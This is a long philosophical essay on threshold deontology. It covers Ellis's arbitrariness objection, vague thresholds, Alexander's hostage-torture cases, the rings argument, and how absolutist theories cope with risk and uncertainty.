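Anyone who excludes enjoyment also has to distinguish preventing harm from providing a benefit. The viewers might say that the show relieves their boredom. If harm means becoming worse off than before, saving a wine collector's cellar from a flood prevents a harm. If it means falling below some decent standard of life, saving the cellar doesn't prevent one, because the collector would still be well above that standard without the wine. Under the first definition, people could describe losing almost any pleasure they are used to as a harm. Alexander's summary of Moore fits the second definition better, because it contrasts averting horrors with benefiting people who are already all right. The second definition still counts giving medicine to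 people in pain and food to people who are starving as preventing harm, so it doesn't make the threshold impossible to reach.

### Whether friends have different thresholds

Most threshold deontologists assume the same threshold applies to everyone. Löschke (2025), in *Agent-Relative Deontological Thresholds*, argues that the threshold can depend on who is acting. His main example comes from the film *Death in Brunswick*. Carl, a cook, is holding a long fork when Mustapha, a kitchen hand, lunges at him, is impaled and dies. Carl is terrified of prison, so his friend Dave helps him hide the body in somebody else's coffin. They later lie to Mustapha's widow and son. Löschke thinks Dave may have been morally required to help, although a stranger would not have been allowed to.

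Löschke argues that what counts as a moral catastrophe can differ from person to person. Dave has known Carl for years and has seen his good qualities firsthand, so Dave can reasonably judge that Carl doesn't deserve to go to prison for an accident. Strangers can't make that judgement with the same confidence. Löschke doesn't think friendship or family ties excuse everything. A politician must not give his unqualified children well-paid government jobs, because he can't reasonably think it a catastrophe if they don't get them.

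Löschke uses "catastrophe" to mean any outcome bad enough to justify breaking the rule in question, which for a lie or a broken promise might not be very bad. Such thresholds are much easier to reach in ordinary life than Moore's threshold for torture. The argument is not very convincing, though. Dave has evidence about Carl that strangers lack, but having better evidence that a threshold has been reached is different from having a lower threshold. Friends are also biased. Mustapha's widow might know just as well that Mustapha didn't deserve to disappear, and Dave's closeness to Carl doesn't help him understand how the lie affects her.

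### What happens past the threshold

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "consequentialism takes over" once the consequences are bad enough. If so, people are required to break the constraint once the threshold is passed, because consequentialists think people ought to do whatever has the best results. Cook likewise thinks it wrong to let severe harm happen once it exceeds the threshold. Alexander leaves open whether breaking the constraint is required or only permitted.

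Causing harm could also become permitted at one threshold and required only at a higher one. Many deontologists think people have a prerogative not to do what would be best overall when that would demand a great sacrifice from them. For example, someone may keep both her kidneys even if a stranger needs one. The encyclopedia suggests that these prerogatives have thresholds as well. Someone with a strong horror of killing might therefore be permitted to kill one person to save fifty, but required to do so only if it would save ten thousand.

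The encyclopedia also notes some uncertainty about how people should reason after the threshold has been reached. Suppose that the multiplier is 50, that killing one person would save a thousand others, and that killing a second person would save two more. There are at least three ways to decide about the second killing:

- A straightforward consequentialist would go ahead, because two lives are more than one.
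- Someone who compares the totals would also go ahead, because 1,002 people saved is far more than fifty for each of the two people killed.
- Someone who applies the multiplier to each killing separately would refuse, because the second killing saves only two people.

Only the last of these answers gives the second victim any real protection. It also follows from counting only the good that would be lost if everyone kept to the constraint, since most of the thousand and two people can be saved without the second killing. Cook reports that Moore compares a threshold to a dam and credits the image to the philosopher Joseph Raz. The bad consequences are the water, which does no damage until it builds up enough to spill over. A dam that overflows still holds back most of the water, so the comparison fits the last answer better than the idea that consequentialism takes over completely.

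A further question is what people owe someone they have justifiably harmed. Ross thought that a person who rightly breaks a promise in order to help someone in distress should feel some compunction and try to make it up to the person who was relying on the promise. Thomson distinguishes infringing a right, which is acting against it with or without justification, from violating it, which is acting against it wrongly. Janik infringes the bystander's right, but on the threshold view he doesn't violate it.

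Johnson argues that the constraint still applies to Janik even when he is right to break it, and supports this by comparing him with Claudia, a rich entrepreneur who saves ten thousand people by giving a million dollars to a charity. In a version of the bomb case with smaller numbers, Janik kills one person and saves 10,001, so he also saves a net ten thousand lives. It would be fine for Claudia to feel excited and proud, but something would be badly wrong with Janik if he felt the same way. Johnson thinks Janik should feel what the philosopher Stephen de Wijze calls "tragic-remorse", which combines guilt and anguish with a recognition that the act was necessary. He also thinks Janik should often make reparations.

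Cook goes a little further and says that the act is still wrong to some degree, although it is right all things considered. Johnson denies that it is wrong but admits that a similar disagreement with de Wijze is mostly about words. Unlike Nagel, neither Cook nor Johnson thinks that every option open to Janik is wrong.

The appeal to remorse is weaker than it looks, because consequentialists can also explain why Janik should feel it. Someone who kills cheerfully whenever it would save more lives than it takes is dangerous, so it is better if people find killing very hard even when it is justified. Compensation makes a more practical difference. Janik can't repay the bystander, but a government that deliberately injures people to prevent a disaster can pay for their treatment, and a threshold deontologist can say that it owes them this even if it made the right decision.

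### Whether the view is still deontological

Smilansky (2003), in *Can Deontologists Be Moderate?*, argues that deontological rules are overriding by definition. In one example, terrorists will destroy a major city unless officials punish an innocent person. Smilansky accepts that punishing the person might be the right decision, but thinks that officials who made it would not be acting as deontologists. On this view, people who sometimes put constraints first and sometimes put consequences first are pluralists, who believe in more than one kind of basic moral consideration.

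Cook's reply depends partly on the high thresholds he thinks any deontologist must accept. He grants that someone who gave constraints and consequences weights of 70 to 30, or 80 to 20, might well be a pluralist. But he thinks constraints also come first in other ways. A threshold deontologist has to work out how serious a constraint is before she can ask how much good would override it. In everyday life she mostly follows the constraints, often without thinking about consequences. Cook also thinks breaking a constraint remains wrong to some extent even past the threshold.

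Cook insists on high thresholds but also says that the threshold for lying is probably much lower than the one for murder. These claims are consistent if "high" means high relative to the wrong. A multiplier of 50 is just as demanding for a small lie as for a killing, but fifty times the harm of a small lie may not be much. If so, a view can count as deontological by Cook's standard and still allow people to break minor constraints fairly often.

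Smilansky may be right about how philosophers should use the word "deontology", and the point has some value as a warning against passing off a mixture of principles as a single one. But it doesn't affect what anyone should do, because a pluralist and a threshold deontologist who accept the same *T*(*h*) will permit the same acts.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the more technical challenge that a sliding-scale threshold can perhaps be shown to give the same verdicts as a form of consequentialism that puts extra weight on what the agent does. It cites a 1982 paper by the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen. Suppose the threshold is a multiple *m* of the harm, and a consequentialist counts every unit of harm that she herself causes as *m* units. If she causes harm *h* to secure a good *B*, the value of her act is *B* − *m* × *h*. She may act if this is at least zero, which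 is true exactly when *B* ≥ *m* × *h*, the threshold deontologist's condition for acting.

The same method works for a fixed surplus, if she also subtracts *K* whenever she breaks a constraint. It even works for absolutism, if she treats breaking a constraint as infinitely bad. *The Paradox of Deontology* (Bruns 2021) discusses consequentialist versions of both moderate and absolute constraints. If every view that can be rewritten this way were consequentialist, absolutism would be too, and the word "consequentialist" would no longer distinguish much.

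The rewritten version is also very different from ordinary consequentialism. Bruns gives the example of someone who could murder his rich uncle and give the inheritance to charity. If he doesn't, a man called James will murder two uncles of his own to raise the same amount. With a multiplier of 50, the first man counts his own murder as 50 deaths and James's murders as two, so he should not kill his uncle. James would count his own two murders as 100 deaths and the first man's as one. They therefore disagree about which outcome is worse, whereas an ordinary consequentialist thinks that two murders are worse than one no matter who is judging.

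The weights may also have to depend on time. Suppose the first man knows that unless he murders one person today, he will murder two people next year. If he counts each of his own murders as 50 deaths, today's murder counts as 50 and next year's as 100, so he should commit the murder today. A deontologist who thinks that he still must not do it would have to give more weight to what he does now than to what he will do later. The formula can be adjusted this way, but the only reason to do so is that the deontologist has already decided that murdering someone today is wrong.

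## Whether a threshold can be set without being arbitrary

Suppose terrorists will kill a hostage unless somebody murders an innocent person for them. Most threshold deontologists think nobody should commit the murder. If the terrorists will instead kill 400 people on a hijacked plane, many would permit the murder. Ellis (1992), in *Deontology and the Arbitrary*, numbers the cases by how many people are saved by murdering one. Act 1 saves one person, Act 2 saves two, and so on up to Act 400. If Act 1 is wrong and Act 400 is right, the verdict has to change at some number, and Ellis thinks a deontologist can give no reason for it to change at that number rather than the next.

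He sets out the problem as four claims that can't all be true:

1. There is a number at which the murder stops being wrong.
2. Any way of picking out that number is arbitrary.
3. The number marks the difference between right and wrong.
4. The difference between right and wrong can't be arbitrary.

This objection is stronger than the complaint that nobody knows what the number is. Ellis compares the belief that a foetus becomes a person at one precise moment, perhaps because God gives it a soul. He thinks this belief is false, but the people who hold it at least have some idea of what they don't know. Suppose the threshold for murder is at Act 27. Everybody already knows how many people would die in Act 26 and in Act 27. It is hard to imagine a discovery that would show why 27 lives are enough and 26 are not.

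Ellis traces the problem to incommensurability, meaning that the wrongness of an act and the benefits of doing it have no common scale. For a deontologist, the wrongness of murder doesn't come from its results, but the case for committing it depends entirely on its results. By contrast, people who disagree about how fast to drive someone with a heart attack to hospital know what to argue about, because speed limits and the rush to hospital both serve to protect people from death and injury. Some deontologists say that a wise person would judge when enough lives are at stake. Ellis calls this answer a bluff, because it doesn't say what the wise person would base that judgment on.

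Ellis's argument may prove too much. If murder and deaths can't be compared at all, there is no more reason to think that saving one life is too little to justify a murder than to think that saving 400 is enough, and Ellis grants those two verdicts only for the sake of argument. But almost everyone agrees that someone should break a promise to meet for lunch to save a drowning child. A deontologist thinks that breaking promises is wrong in itself, and can still rank it as less serious than letting the child drown. Ellis could fairly reply that ranking easy cases doesn't explain them, but an unexplained ranking is a smaller problem than a contradiction.

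In *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, Moore argues that the more stringent duty wins on both sides of the threshold. Below it, the duty not to torture is more stringent than the duty to prevent harm, and above it the order is reversed. The threshold is just the point where the order changes. Similarly, if sand trickles onto one side of a pair of scales with a brick on the other, some grain will tip the scales, but nobody has to explain what is special about that grain.

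This is a good answer to the charge that thresholds are an ad hoc addition, but it answers Ellis only if duties have something like weights, which he denies. Moore accepts that "stringent" needs a definition that doesn't assume which duty wins. If the more stringent duty is just whichever one wins, nobody can use the theory to decide when to stop refusing.

### Vague boundaries

Perhaps the threshold has no exact number to explain. No single hair separates being bald from not being bald, yet some men are clearly bald. Schoenfield (2016) gives moral examples in *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness*. A father watching his two-year-old daughter in a park may look away for a second but not for five minutes, and there is probably no exact second at which looking away becomes wrong. Likewise, it is wrong to amputate someone's arm to save one other person's life but permissible to save a billion,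 and there are unclear cases in between.

Schoenfield argues that if moral facts are independent of what anyone thinks, moral vagueness is in the facts. Even someone who knew everything and spoke a perfect language might then find no exact threshold. Sud, in *Moral Vagueness as Semantic Vagueness*, replies that people who believe in such facts can still attribute the vagueness to moral language. Threshold deontologists can decline to defend an exact number on either view.

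Ellis anticipated this reply and thinks it misses the point. The claim that murder becomes permissible when it would save somewhere between 50 and 60 lives needs a reason just as much as the claim that it does so at 57, including a reason why the range isn't 7 to 20. The boundary between red and orange is also vague, but people broadly agree on which shades are clearly red or clearly orange, and that agreement is enough for colours. Ellis thinks agreement can't be enough in morality, because a person has to be able to judge that everyone around her is wrong.

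A threshold deontologist who appeals to vagueness therefore doesn't have to choose between 56 and 57, but still has to choose between about 50 and about 5,000. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* discusses the parallel problem of how much of some capacity a being needs to have moral status. It also rejects the reply that such thresholds are merely vague, and proposes that crossing one makes a moderate difference rather than a radical one. A threshold deontologist could say something similar about killing. Act 49 might be slightly wrong and Act 51 slightly better than refusing, so a small mistake about the threshold would not be a terrible moral error. Seidel (2026) discusses a related claim by the philosopher Peterson, that anyone who accepts a certain compromise between utilitarian and deontological theories ought to believe that right and wrong come in degrees. If they do,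 the threshold's exact location matters less, but its approximate location is still unsettled, and a mistake of several thousand lives would not be small.

### Asking people where the threshold is

Cook accepts that the two considerations are incommensurable but thinks ordinary moral judgement can still locate the threshold. Cook's threshold is a range. If it runs from 50 to 100 lives, murder is forbidden when it would save fewer than 50 people, optional within the range and required above it. The range begins where people's intuitions, on average, become fuzzy and ends where they become clear again. Cook calls this solution democratic and would apply it separately to each culture. Cook sees nothing arbitrary about consulting common sense, because threshold deontology is supposed to systematize common-sense morality.

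Cook quotes Alexander, who says that even if almost everyone's intuition favoured a threshold of 56, he would want a deeper explanation of why that intuition should settle the matter. Ellis says that if everybody agreed on 50 and nobody could say why, it would be "an utterly bizarre mystery". Cook replies that no deeper explanation is needed, because the theory takes people's intuitions for granted. He adds that thresholds can change as people reflect and argue with one another.

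Ellis and Alexander have the stronger argument here. Surveys can measure where people put their thresholds, but Cook also needs the results to make those thresholds correct. Suppose a society thinks it is fine to torture one prisoner to save three citizens. On Cook's view, a reformer who says that three is far too few would be mistaken until enough people agreed with her. Cook admits that the method might give some cultures low thresholds, and leaves the problem for later work.

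The method also requires choices that common sense doesn't settle. Cook leaves out people with absolutist or consequentialist intuitions on the grounds that they reject common sense, which partly decides the result in advance. The threshold also depends on which average is used. If half of the remaining people say 10 lives and half say 10,000, the ordinary average is 5,005, but the geometric mean, which is often better for numbers of such different sizes, is about 316. Finally, people who are unsure whether a murder is right need not think it optional. A doctor who can't tell whether an operation will help or harm a patient doesn't conclude that operating and not operating are both fine.

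A more modest version would treat people's judgements as evidence of how serious a wrong is. Widespread disagreement would then be a reason to be uncertain about the threshold, and there would be no need to average the conflicting judgements.

### Alexander's three cases

Suppose it is permissible to torture one innocent person only if at least 100 lives are at stake. Alexander argues that this threshold leads to absurd results. Cook quotes three of his cases and answers each.

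Suppose torturing an innocent person is permitted only if it would save at least 100 lives. A terrorist has hidden 100 hostages in different places, each with a bomb set to go off at noon. The police torture his innocent mother on live television until he calls and tells them where one hostage is. Once they free that hostage, only 99 people are in danger, so it seems the police have to stop. They have then tortured a woman to save one life, which the threshold was supposed to forbid. Alexander adds that the other 99 hostages served only to help justify a rescue that didn't include them.

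Cook replies that the police should carry on. On this view, the torture is justified because the whole process will save 100 people, and this remains true when 99 are left, or even one. If the terrorist was always going to stop talking after fifty, the torture was never permissible. This avoids the absurd result, but it oddly implies that an officer who takes over when one hostage is left would be torturing a woman to save one person, with rescues that have already happened as the justification.

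A threshold set as a multiple of the harm avoids the paradox. Suppose the rule requires one life saved for every minute of torture, and the police expect to need 100 minutes to free 100 hostages. After the first minute, they need another 99 minutes to free 99 people, so they may continue. If they then learn that freeing the last hostage will take another hour, they have to stop. The paradox returns if torturing someone even briefly requires saving a fixed number of lives. Many deontologists would say that it does, since a minute of torture is already a terrible wrong.

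**The man lured into danger.** This time there are 99 hostages and one bomb, so the police may not torture the mother. A man in a wheelchair is far enough away to survive the explosion, though it might injure him. The police trick him into moving closer, where it would kill him. With 100 lives now at stake, they may torture the mother, and they do. The terrorist talks, and everyone is saved. It seems absurd that the police could make torture permissible by putting one more person in danger. The man may even be better off, because he no longer risks an injury.

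Cook says the police were wrong to lure the man. They used him as a means to torturing somebody else, and 100 lives are only just enough to justify the torture, so they can't justify luring him as well. A million lives could justify both. But Cook concedes that once the man is in place, the police may torture the mother. If a corrupt officer lures him, honest colleagues may then torture her, so she loses her protection because of a trick played on someone else.

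It would be better not to count anyone whom the police have endangered in order to reach the threshold. Alexander and Cook already agree that people can't create a threshold by volunteering, so the man's life would not count if he wheeled himself towards the bomb to make the torture permissible. Excluding people whom the police lure there would extend the same idea. This exclusion wouldn't help if the man had wandered over by accident, but that case shows only that a sharp threshold makes one life decisive, which is Ellis's objection again.

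In one of Alexander's cases, a terrorist holds 100 hostages, and the police have the terrorist's innocent brother and sister. The police don't know whether torturing one sibling would be enough to save the hostages, so they torture both. With 100 hostages, the threshold permits torturing one sibling but not both. Alexander asks whether the police violated the rights of both siblings or only one, and if only one, which.

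If it took both tortures to make the terrorist talk, Cook says both were wrong, because 100 lives can justify only one. If one would have been enough, Cook thinks the police broke the constraint against torture once without justification, but that this wrong was not against either sibling. Cook calls it an impersonal harm. This is a strange view for a deontologist, particularly one who bases constraints on what people owe their victims. It implies that neither the brother nor the sister would have a complaint about the unjustified torture, even though both were tortured.

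A simpler answer is that the police wronged both siblings by ignoring each one's claim to some chance of being spared. Each had that claim because the police had permission to torture only one of them. The police should have chosen one, perhaps by drawing lots, and waited to see whether the torture worked. On this account, the unjustified harm they caused still totals only one torture.

None of the three cases shows that thresholds are incoherent. The hostage and wheelchair cases depend on a sharp line between 99 and 100, so they are much less troubling if the threshold is vague. The sibling case shows that a threshold has to apply to everything the police do to reach their goal, rather than to each victim separately.

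### The rings argument

A post on the blog Bentham's Newsletter, *Moderate Deontology Requires Thinking That the Fact That Some Action Causes Other…*, raises a problem that doesn't depend on a sharp line. Suppose a person should kill one innocent to prevent more than 100 deaths, but not to prevent fewer. There are three rings of people, containing 1, 12 and 144 people. The person in the first ring can kill someone or pass the choice to all 12 people in the second. Each of them can kill someone or pass the choice to 12 people in the third. Everyone in the third ring will kill someone.

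The argument then goes like this:

1. Someone in the second ring who passes the choice on allows 12 deaths. That is far below 100, so she should pass.
2. If all 12 people in the second ring do as they should, 144 people die. That is above 100, so the person in the first ring should kill.
3. If all 12 in the second ring wrongly kill instead, only 12 people die, so the person in the first ring should pass.
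4. Passing is therefore right for the first person only if enough people in the second ring will act wrongly.
5. But it can't count in favour of an act that it leads other people to do wrong.

The arithmetic works, although the post says at one point that fourteen people would die if someone in the second ring passed, and its set-up makes it twelve. If *k* people in the second ring kill, the total number of deaths is *k* + 12 × (12 − *k*), or 144 − 11*k*. With four killers it is exactly 100, and with five it is 89, so passing is clearly right only if at least five people in the second ring will do wrong. A vague threshold doesn't block the argument, which needs only a ring size that is clearly below the threshold and whose square is clearly above it. If the threshold is somewhere between 50 and 200, rings of 1, 20 and 400 people would work.

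The second step assumes that killing is required above the threshold. If it is only permitted, the person in the first ring may always pass, whatever the others will do, so the fourth step fails. The argument therefore works against Cook, who thinks killing eventually becomes a duty, but not against someone who thinks it only becomes optional.

The fifth step is the weakest. The reason to pass is that fewer people will die, and the wrongdoing is only how that happens. One of the post's readers replied similarly that the first person only needs to know whether passing will cause more than 100 deaths. Another pointed out that giving moral people extra choices can be bad if doing the right thing will make matters worse.

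Absolutists avoid the fourth step because they think the person in the first ring must pass no matter what, but they also have trouble with the fifth. Suppose she can't kill anyone herself and has to choose the 12 people in the second ring. If she picks scrupulous people, 144 will die, and if she picks killers, 12 will. An absolutist who cares at all about saving lives has a reason to pick the killers. The same blogger argues more generally in *Debate with Truth-Teller Part 1* that deontology means wanting other people to do wrong, and he credits a more sophisticated version of the argument to the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell. Chappell's *The Cost of Constraints* (2021) starts from the familiar case of killing one person to prevent five murders. An onlooker who wants as few murders as possible has to hope for a killing that both absolutists and threshold deontologists would usually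 condemn. If the rings argument succeeds, it supports consequentialism, which implies that everyone in the first two rings should kill rather than pass.

### What follows if the objection succeeds

Someone who gives up on thresholds could become an absolutist or a consequentialist. Ellis thinks consequentialism is more likely to avoid the same kind of inconsistency. Its multiplier of 1 isn't arbitrary, since it is the point at which an act does more good than harm. But consequentialists still have to compare different kinds of harm, such as a death and a year of severe pain, and Ellis doubts that the measurements they need are coherent. They also have to accept that the surgeon should kill the healthy patient.

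Absolutists don't need to say how many lives are enough, but they do need to decide other things, such as who counts as innocent. Cassam (2024) notes that people dispute this, including whether all civilians are innocent. In a footnote to *Torture and the Balance of Evils*, Moore considers a terrorist's wife who could prevent the harm by speaking. He thinks it matters a great deal whether she has a good reason to keep quiet, such as a death threat from the terrorists. Applying this distinction would require deciding how frightening the threat has to be.

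It is also unclear what counts as causing harm. Many people think that someone who turns a runaway trolley towards one worker is less responsible for his death than someone who pushes him in front of it. Moore suggests in another footnote that people with this intuition treat causing as a matter of degree, though he has doubts about whether it is. If it is, an absolutist has to say how much causing is too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that the more narrowly deontologists define what a rule forbids, the more they invite people to evade it, a danger that the legal scholar Leo Katz calls "avoision". The police who lure the man in the wheelchair exploit a threshold in much the same way.

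An absolutist can often give a reason for roughly where a border should be, as Fried does for torture, whereas Ellis thinks nobody can do this for a threshold of 50. But the exact position of the border matters more for an absolutist. Suppose interrogators make a prisoner stand for longer and longer, until it becomes torture. Just before that point, the absolutist may weigh the prisoner's pain against the lives it would save. Just after it, saving even a million lives wouldn't justify continuing. A threshold that rises gradually with the harm has no such jump.

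It would also be strange to become an absolutist just because nobody can defend an exact threshold. The father in the park can't say exactly how long he may look away from his daughter, but he shouldn't conclude that he must watch her every second.

Ellis would rather keep the middle ground and accept some arbitrariness. A legislature that wanted to allow killing in extreme emergencies could use the purpose of the law to work out roughly where the line should be, then pick a point within that range. Ellis suggests thinking of moral requirements in the same way, as rules that share the law's aims but that legal institutions can't put into effect. This view requires giving up the idea that murder is wrong in itself, which is the main reason for being a deontologist.

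A threshold deontologist could use the method without accepting the theory, and treat any particular multiplier as a working figure from a range she finds plausible. If that range runs from 10 to 1,000, she can still say that it is wrong to kill one person to save five and permissible to kill one to save a million. She has no definite answer about killing one to save two hundred, so she can't say whether she disagrees with an absolutist about that case.

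## Acts that only risk causing suffering

Most of the people in the examples so far know what their acts will do, as Janik knows that the bystander will die. In ordinary life hardly anyone is that sure. A driver taking a friend to the airport might hit a pedestrian, and someone making plans for Saturday might have forgotten promising the day to someone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* adds that people can be unsure whether a stranger who endangers them means to do it, and even unsure of their own motives. The article also finds it plausible that every act carries some risk of breaking a constraint. A rule against ever making an innocent person suffer doesn't settle whether an act with a one-in-a-million chance of doing so is allowed, so an absolutist also needs a rule for handling probabilities.

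Smith and Jackson (2006) make this point in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* with the case of a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot him. Suppose morality permits killing someone who is trying to murder ten people, but absolutely forbids killing someone who endangers them by accident. The person with the rifle can't tell whether the skier intends to kill them. The question is how sure she must be that he does before she may shoot.

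Many absolutists would reject the set-up because a skier who is about to kill ten people isn't innocent in Anscombe and Nagel's sense, even if he has no idea what he is doing. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, therefore prefers the example of criminal trials, where the ban on punishing innocent people is much less controversial. A jury has the same problem as the person with the rifle, because it can't be certain that a defendant is guilty.

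### Three policies on probability

An absolutist could forbid any act that has any chance of breaking the rule. Juries could then never convict anyone, and nobody could drive. If there is an absolute duty to keep promises, the same view would make every act wrong, because any act might break a forgotten promise.

An absolutist could instead apply the rule only to acts that are certain to break it. Huemer objects that the rule would then almost never apply. An interrogator about to torture an apparently innocent prisoner can't be completely sure the prisoner is innocent, so he could go ahead if enough lives were at stake. This absolutist would give much the same advice as a threshold deontologist.

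The remaining policy is a risk threshold, a probability above which an act is wrong whatever its benefits. Below it, enough good can justify the act. Suppose the threshold is 5%, and two skiers on different slopes are each about to kill a different group of ten people. Each skier has a 4% chance of being innocent, and these chances are independent.

- Shooting the first skier carries a 4% risk of killing an innocent person. This is below 5%, and saving ten people is a large benefit, so the shooting is permissible.
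- Shooting the second skier is permissible for the same reason, whether or not the first is dead.
- The chance that both skiers are guilty is 0.96 × 0.96 = 0.9216. Shooting both therefore carries a risk of 1 − 0.9216 = 0.0784, or 7.84%, of killing at least one innocent person. This is above 5%, so shooting both is wrong.

Smaller risks also add up, but more slowly. If each shooting carries a 1% risk, five carry a combined risk of 4.9%, and six carry 5.85%.

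This is a strange result, because shooting both skiers is just shooting the first and shooting the second. Huemer proposes the principle that if it is fine to do A whether or not one does B, and fine to do B whether or not one does A, then it is fine to do both. The words "whether or not" exclude cases like a bomb that an officer could defuse by cutting either the red wire or the blue wire, but would set off by cutting both. The skiers are different, because shooting one changes nothing about the other.

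The risk threshold also needs a number, and it is hard to justify choosing 5% rather than 6%. Absolutists who criticise threshold deontologists for being unable to say how many lives are enough have a similar problem with probabilities.

The obvious repair is to apply the risk threshold to everything a person does, so that each shooting counts toward a single limit. Huemer thinks this would make criminal justice impossible. Even if courts convicted only people whose chance of innocence was one in 20,000, a thousandth of the threshold, a million convictions would punish about fifty innocent people. If each juror has a separate limit, a juror who once convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence has to be about 99% sure next time, while a new juror needs to be only 95% sure.

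### Counting the risk to each victim

In *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) reply that a constraint can rest on what each individual is entitled to object to. Each skier can object only to the 4% risk that he himself is an innocent victim. Nobody faces a risk of 7.84%, so shooting both is permissible. This fits well with the separateness of persons. It also permits courts to punish people, even though they are almost certain to punish some innocent people every year, because the chance that they will punish any particular innocent person is small.

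The same difficulty arises when the risks all fall on one person. *Morality Under Risk* (Lee-Stronach 2018) describes a patient with three life-threatening conditions, each of which needs a drug that might harm her. If each drug carries a 4% risk of harm, taking all three carries a risk of about 11.5%. If the threshold for permissible risk is 5%, giving her each drug is permissible but giving her all three is not. Huemer grants that such cases are rarer and perhaps less troubling.

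Huemer also has a more damaging example. Joe is fighting a just war, and the most risk he may impose on any innocent person is 10%. He can end the war, and save many more lives than he takes, in any of three ways:

- He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant.
- He can bomb a building with 500 people in it. There is a 10% chance that they are all innocent and a 90% chance that they are all combatants.
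- He can have a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a nuclear missile, killing a million innocent people.

Shooting the brother is clearly the least bad of these, but it is the only one that exceeds the limit. Each person in the ten cities faces a risk of exactly 10%. If the computer displayed the name of the city before Joe launched the missile, the risk to the people there would rise to 100% and he would have to stop. But the launch would kill just as many people if he didn't look at the screen. Aboodi and colleagues could add a limit on the chance of wronging anybody at all, but that would bring back the problem with the two skiers.

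### Relying on intentions

An absolutist who forbids only intended harm might seem to avoid the problem of risk, because a driver who can't rule out killing a pedestrian can still be sure that she isn't trying to. Huemer mentions the worry that people may have unconscious intentions, but thinks an absolutist could deal with it by forbidding only consciously intended harm.

His main objection concerns people who harm someone on purpose without knowing whether that person is innocent. A jury intends to punish the defendant, and the person with the rifle intends to shoot the skier. An absolutist might say that neither intends to harm an innocent person, since both would rather their target was guilty. But the terror bomber could say something similar. His plan would work just as well if everyone in the city were an enemy soldier, so their innocence is no part of his plan. To condemn him, the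 absolutist has to say that it is wrong to harm people on purpose when there is good reason to think they are innocent, and then she has to say how likely their innocence must be.

This objection defeats only part of the reply, since most everyday risks, including those of driving, are risks of side effects. But the absolutist still has to decide which of these risks are worth taking, probably by weighing the likely harm against the likely benefit.

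### An argument for a threshold of one half

In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney uses stochastic dominance to try to justify putting the risk threshold in a particular place. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some level. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a coin lands heads, and another pays $2 if it lands tails. The second ticket dominates the first, because each has a 50% chance of paying at least $1 and only the second can pay $2. There is therefore no good reason to choose the first ticket, even though it pays more if the coin lands heads.

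Tarsney applies this to someone who has tickets to a big game but may have promised to help his friend Petunia paint her house. If he made no promise, going to the game is worth 20 and painting is worth 5. To represent an absolute duty, Tarsney gives keeping a promise infinite positive value and breaking one infinite negative value. If there is a 50% chance that he promised, his prospects are:

| Option | Worth at least 5 | Worth at least 20 | Keeps a promise |
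|---|---|---|---|
| Painting | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Going to the game | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Painting dominates, so he ought to paint. If the chance that he promised is only 49%, the game has a 51% chance of being worth at least 20, compared with 49% for painting, so painting no longer dominates. The risk threshold in this case is therefore 50%. It falls to 40% if there is a one-in-three chance that his team will lose and make the trip miserable.

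This is a real reason for a particular number, but the number is very high. A judge could punish a defendant who had a 49% chance of being innocent, and the same threshold would apply to killings and white lies. Tarsney admits that this is a weakness and treats the result as a minimum, which deontologists could make stricter on other grounds. The argument also depends on the value of keeping the promise. Refraining from torture doesn't seem to be a magnificent achievement. If it has only ordinary value, then in simple cases like this one refraining doesn't dominate until torture is certain to be wrong. (Tarsney says that an agent with enough background uncertainty about the value of her options doesn't need this assumption, and that her threshold can then be much lower.)

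For the two skiers, Tarsney suggests judging each choice separately. Deontologists already think that people shouldn't tell a lie now to avoid telling five later, so they don't add up wrongs across choices. Shooting both skiers is then permissible because each shooting is. Smith and Jackson anticipated this by imagining a marksman who can hit both skiers with one bullet. Tarsney replies that the marksman is still making two choices, but carrying them out with one movement. But if the marksman can only shoot both or neither, there is just one choice, with a risk of 7.84%. So the marksman may kill both skiers with one bullet only if it was also possible to shoot them separately. Tarsney accepts this as a drawback of the view.

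He also gives an argument that puts pressure on any absolutist who tolerates some risk:

1. Someone may run a 1% risk of killing an innocent person in order to save ten others.
2. If so, a thousand people may each do this, with different potential victims.
3. If so, one person may do it a thousand times in the course of her life.
4. If so, she may do it all at once, by pressing a thousand buttons.
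5. If so, she may press a master button that has the same effect.
6. If so, she may press the master button even if there are no others.
7. If so, she may press it even if exactly ten innocent people are certain to die.
8. If so, she may press it even if she knows their names.

She may therefore kill ten named people to save 10,000. By the sixth step, the chance that at least one innocent person will die is already about 99.996%. Tarsney thinks the sixth step is the least bad one for an absolutist to reject, but rejecting it means that whether a killing is permissible depends on whether there are other buttons. The seventh step seems easier to resist, since many people care about the difference between risking deaths and being sure of them, although the person pressing the button in the sixth step is already almost sure that someone will die.

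### Which kinds of absolutism survive

Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, argues that the critics have run together different kinds of absolutism. He sets out what a satisfactory theory has to do:

- It gives a verdict on every morally significant act.
- It forbids some acts that are not certain to break a constraint.
- It permits some acts that might break one.
- It gives the same verdict on morally equivalent acts, including when someone describes the same conduct as one plan or as several separate acts.
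- When someone has to choose between two acts that do equal good, it permits only the less wrongful one.

He proves that no theory can meet all these conditions if it forbids acts purely because of their own features, whatever the alternatives. Such a theory needs a fixed limit on risk. If the moral features of separate acts don't affect one another, enough permissible risks will add up to a forbidden one, so the theory will both permit and forbid the same conduct. It also gives poor guidance when every option is over the limit. With a limit of 5%, a doctor who had to choose between a 6% risk and a 60% risk of wronging a patient would learn only that both were forbidden.

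The remaining theories compare the available options but don't allow more wrongness in exchange for more good. Lee-Stronach describes two. Under the first, people should minimise expected wrongness and consider how much good they can do only when their options are equally wrongful. It meets all the conditions, but only because the third condition is so weak. If letting the avalanche happen carries no risk of breaking a constraint, the rule forbids shooting the skier even if there is only a one-in-a-billion chance that he is innocent. It permits a risky act only when no alternative is less likely to be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this approach "implausibly fanatical".

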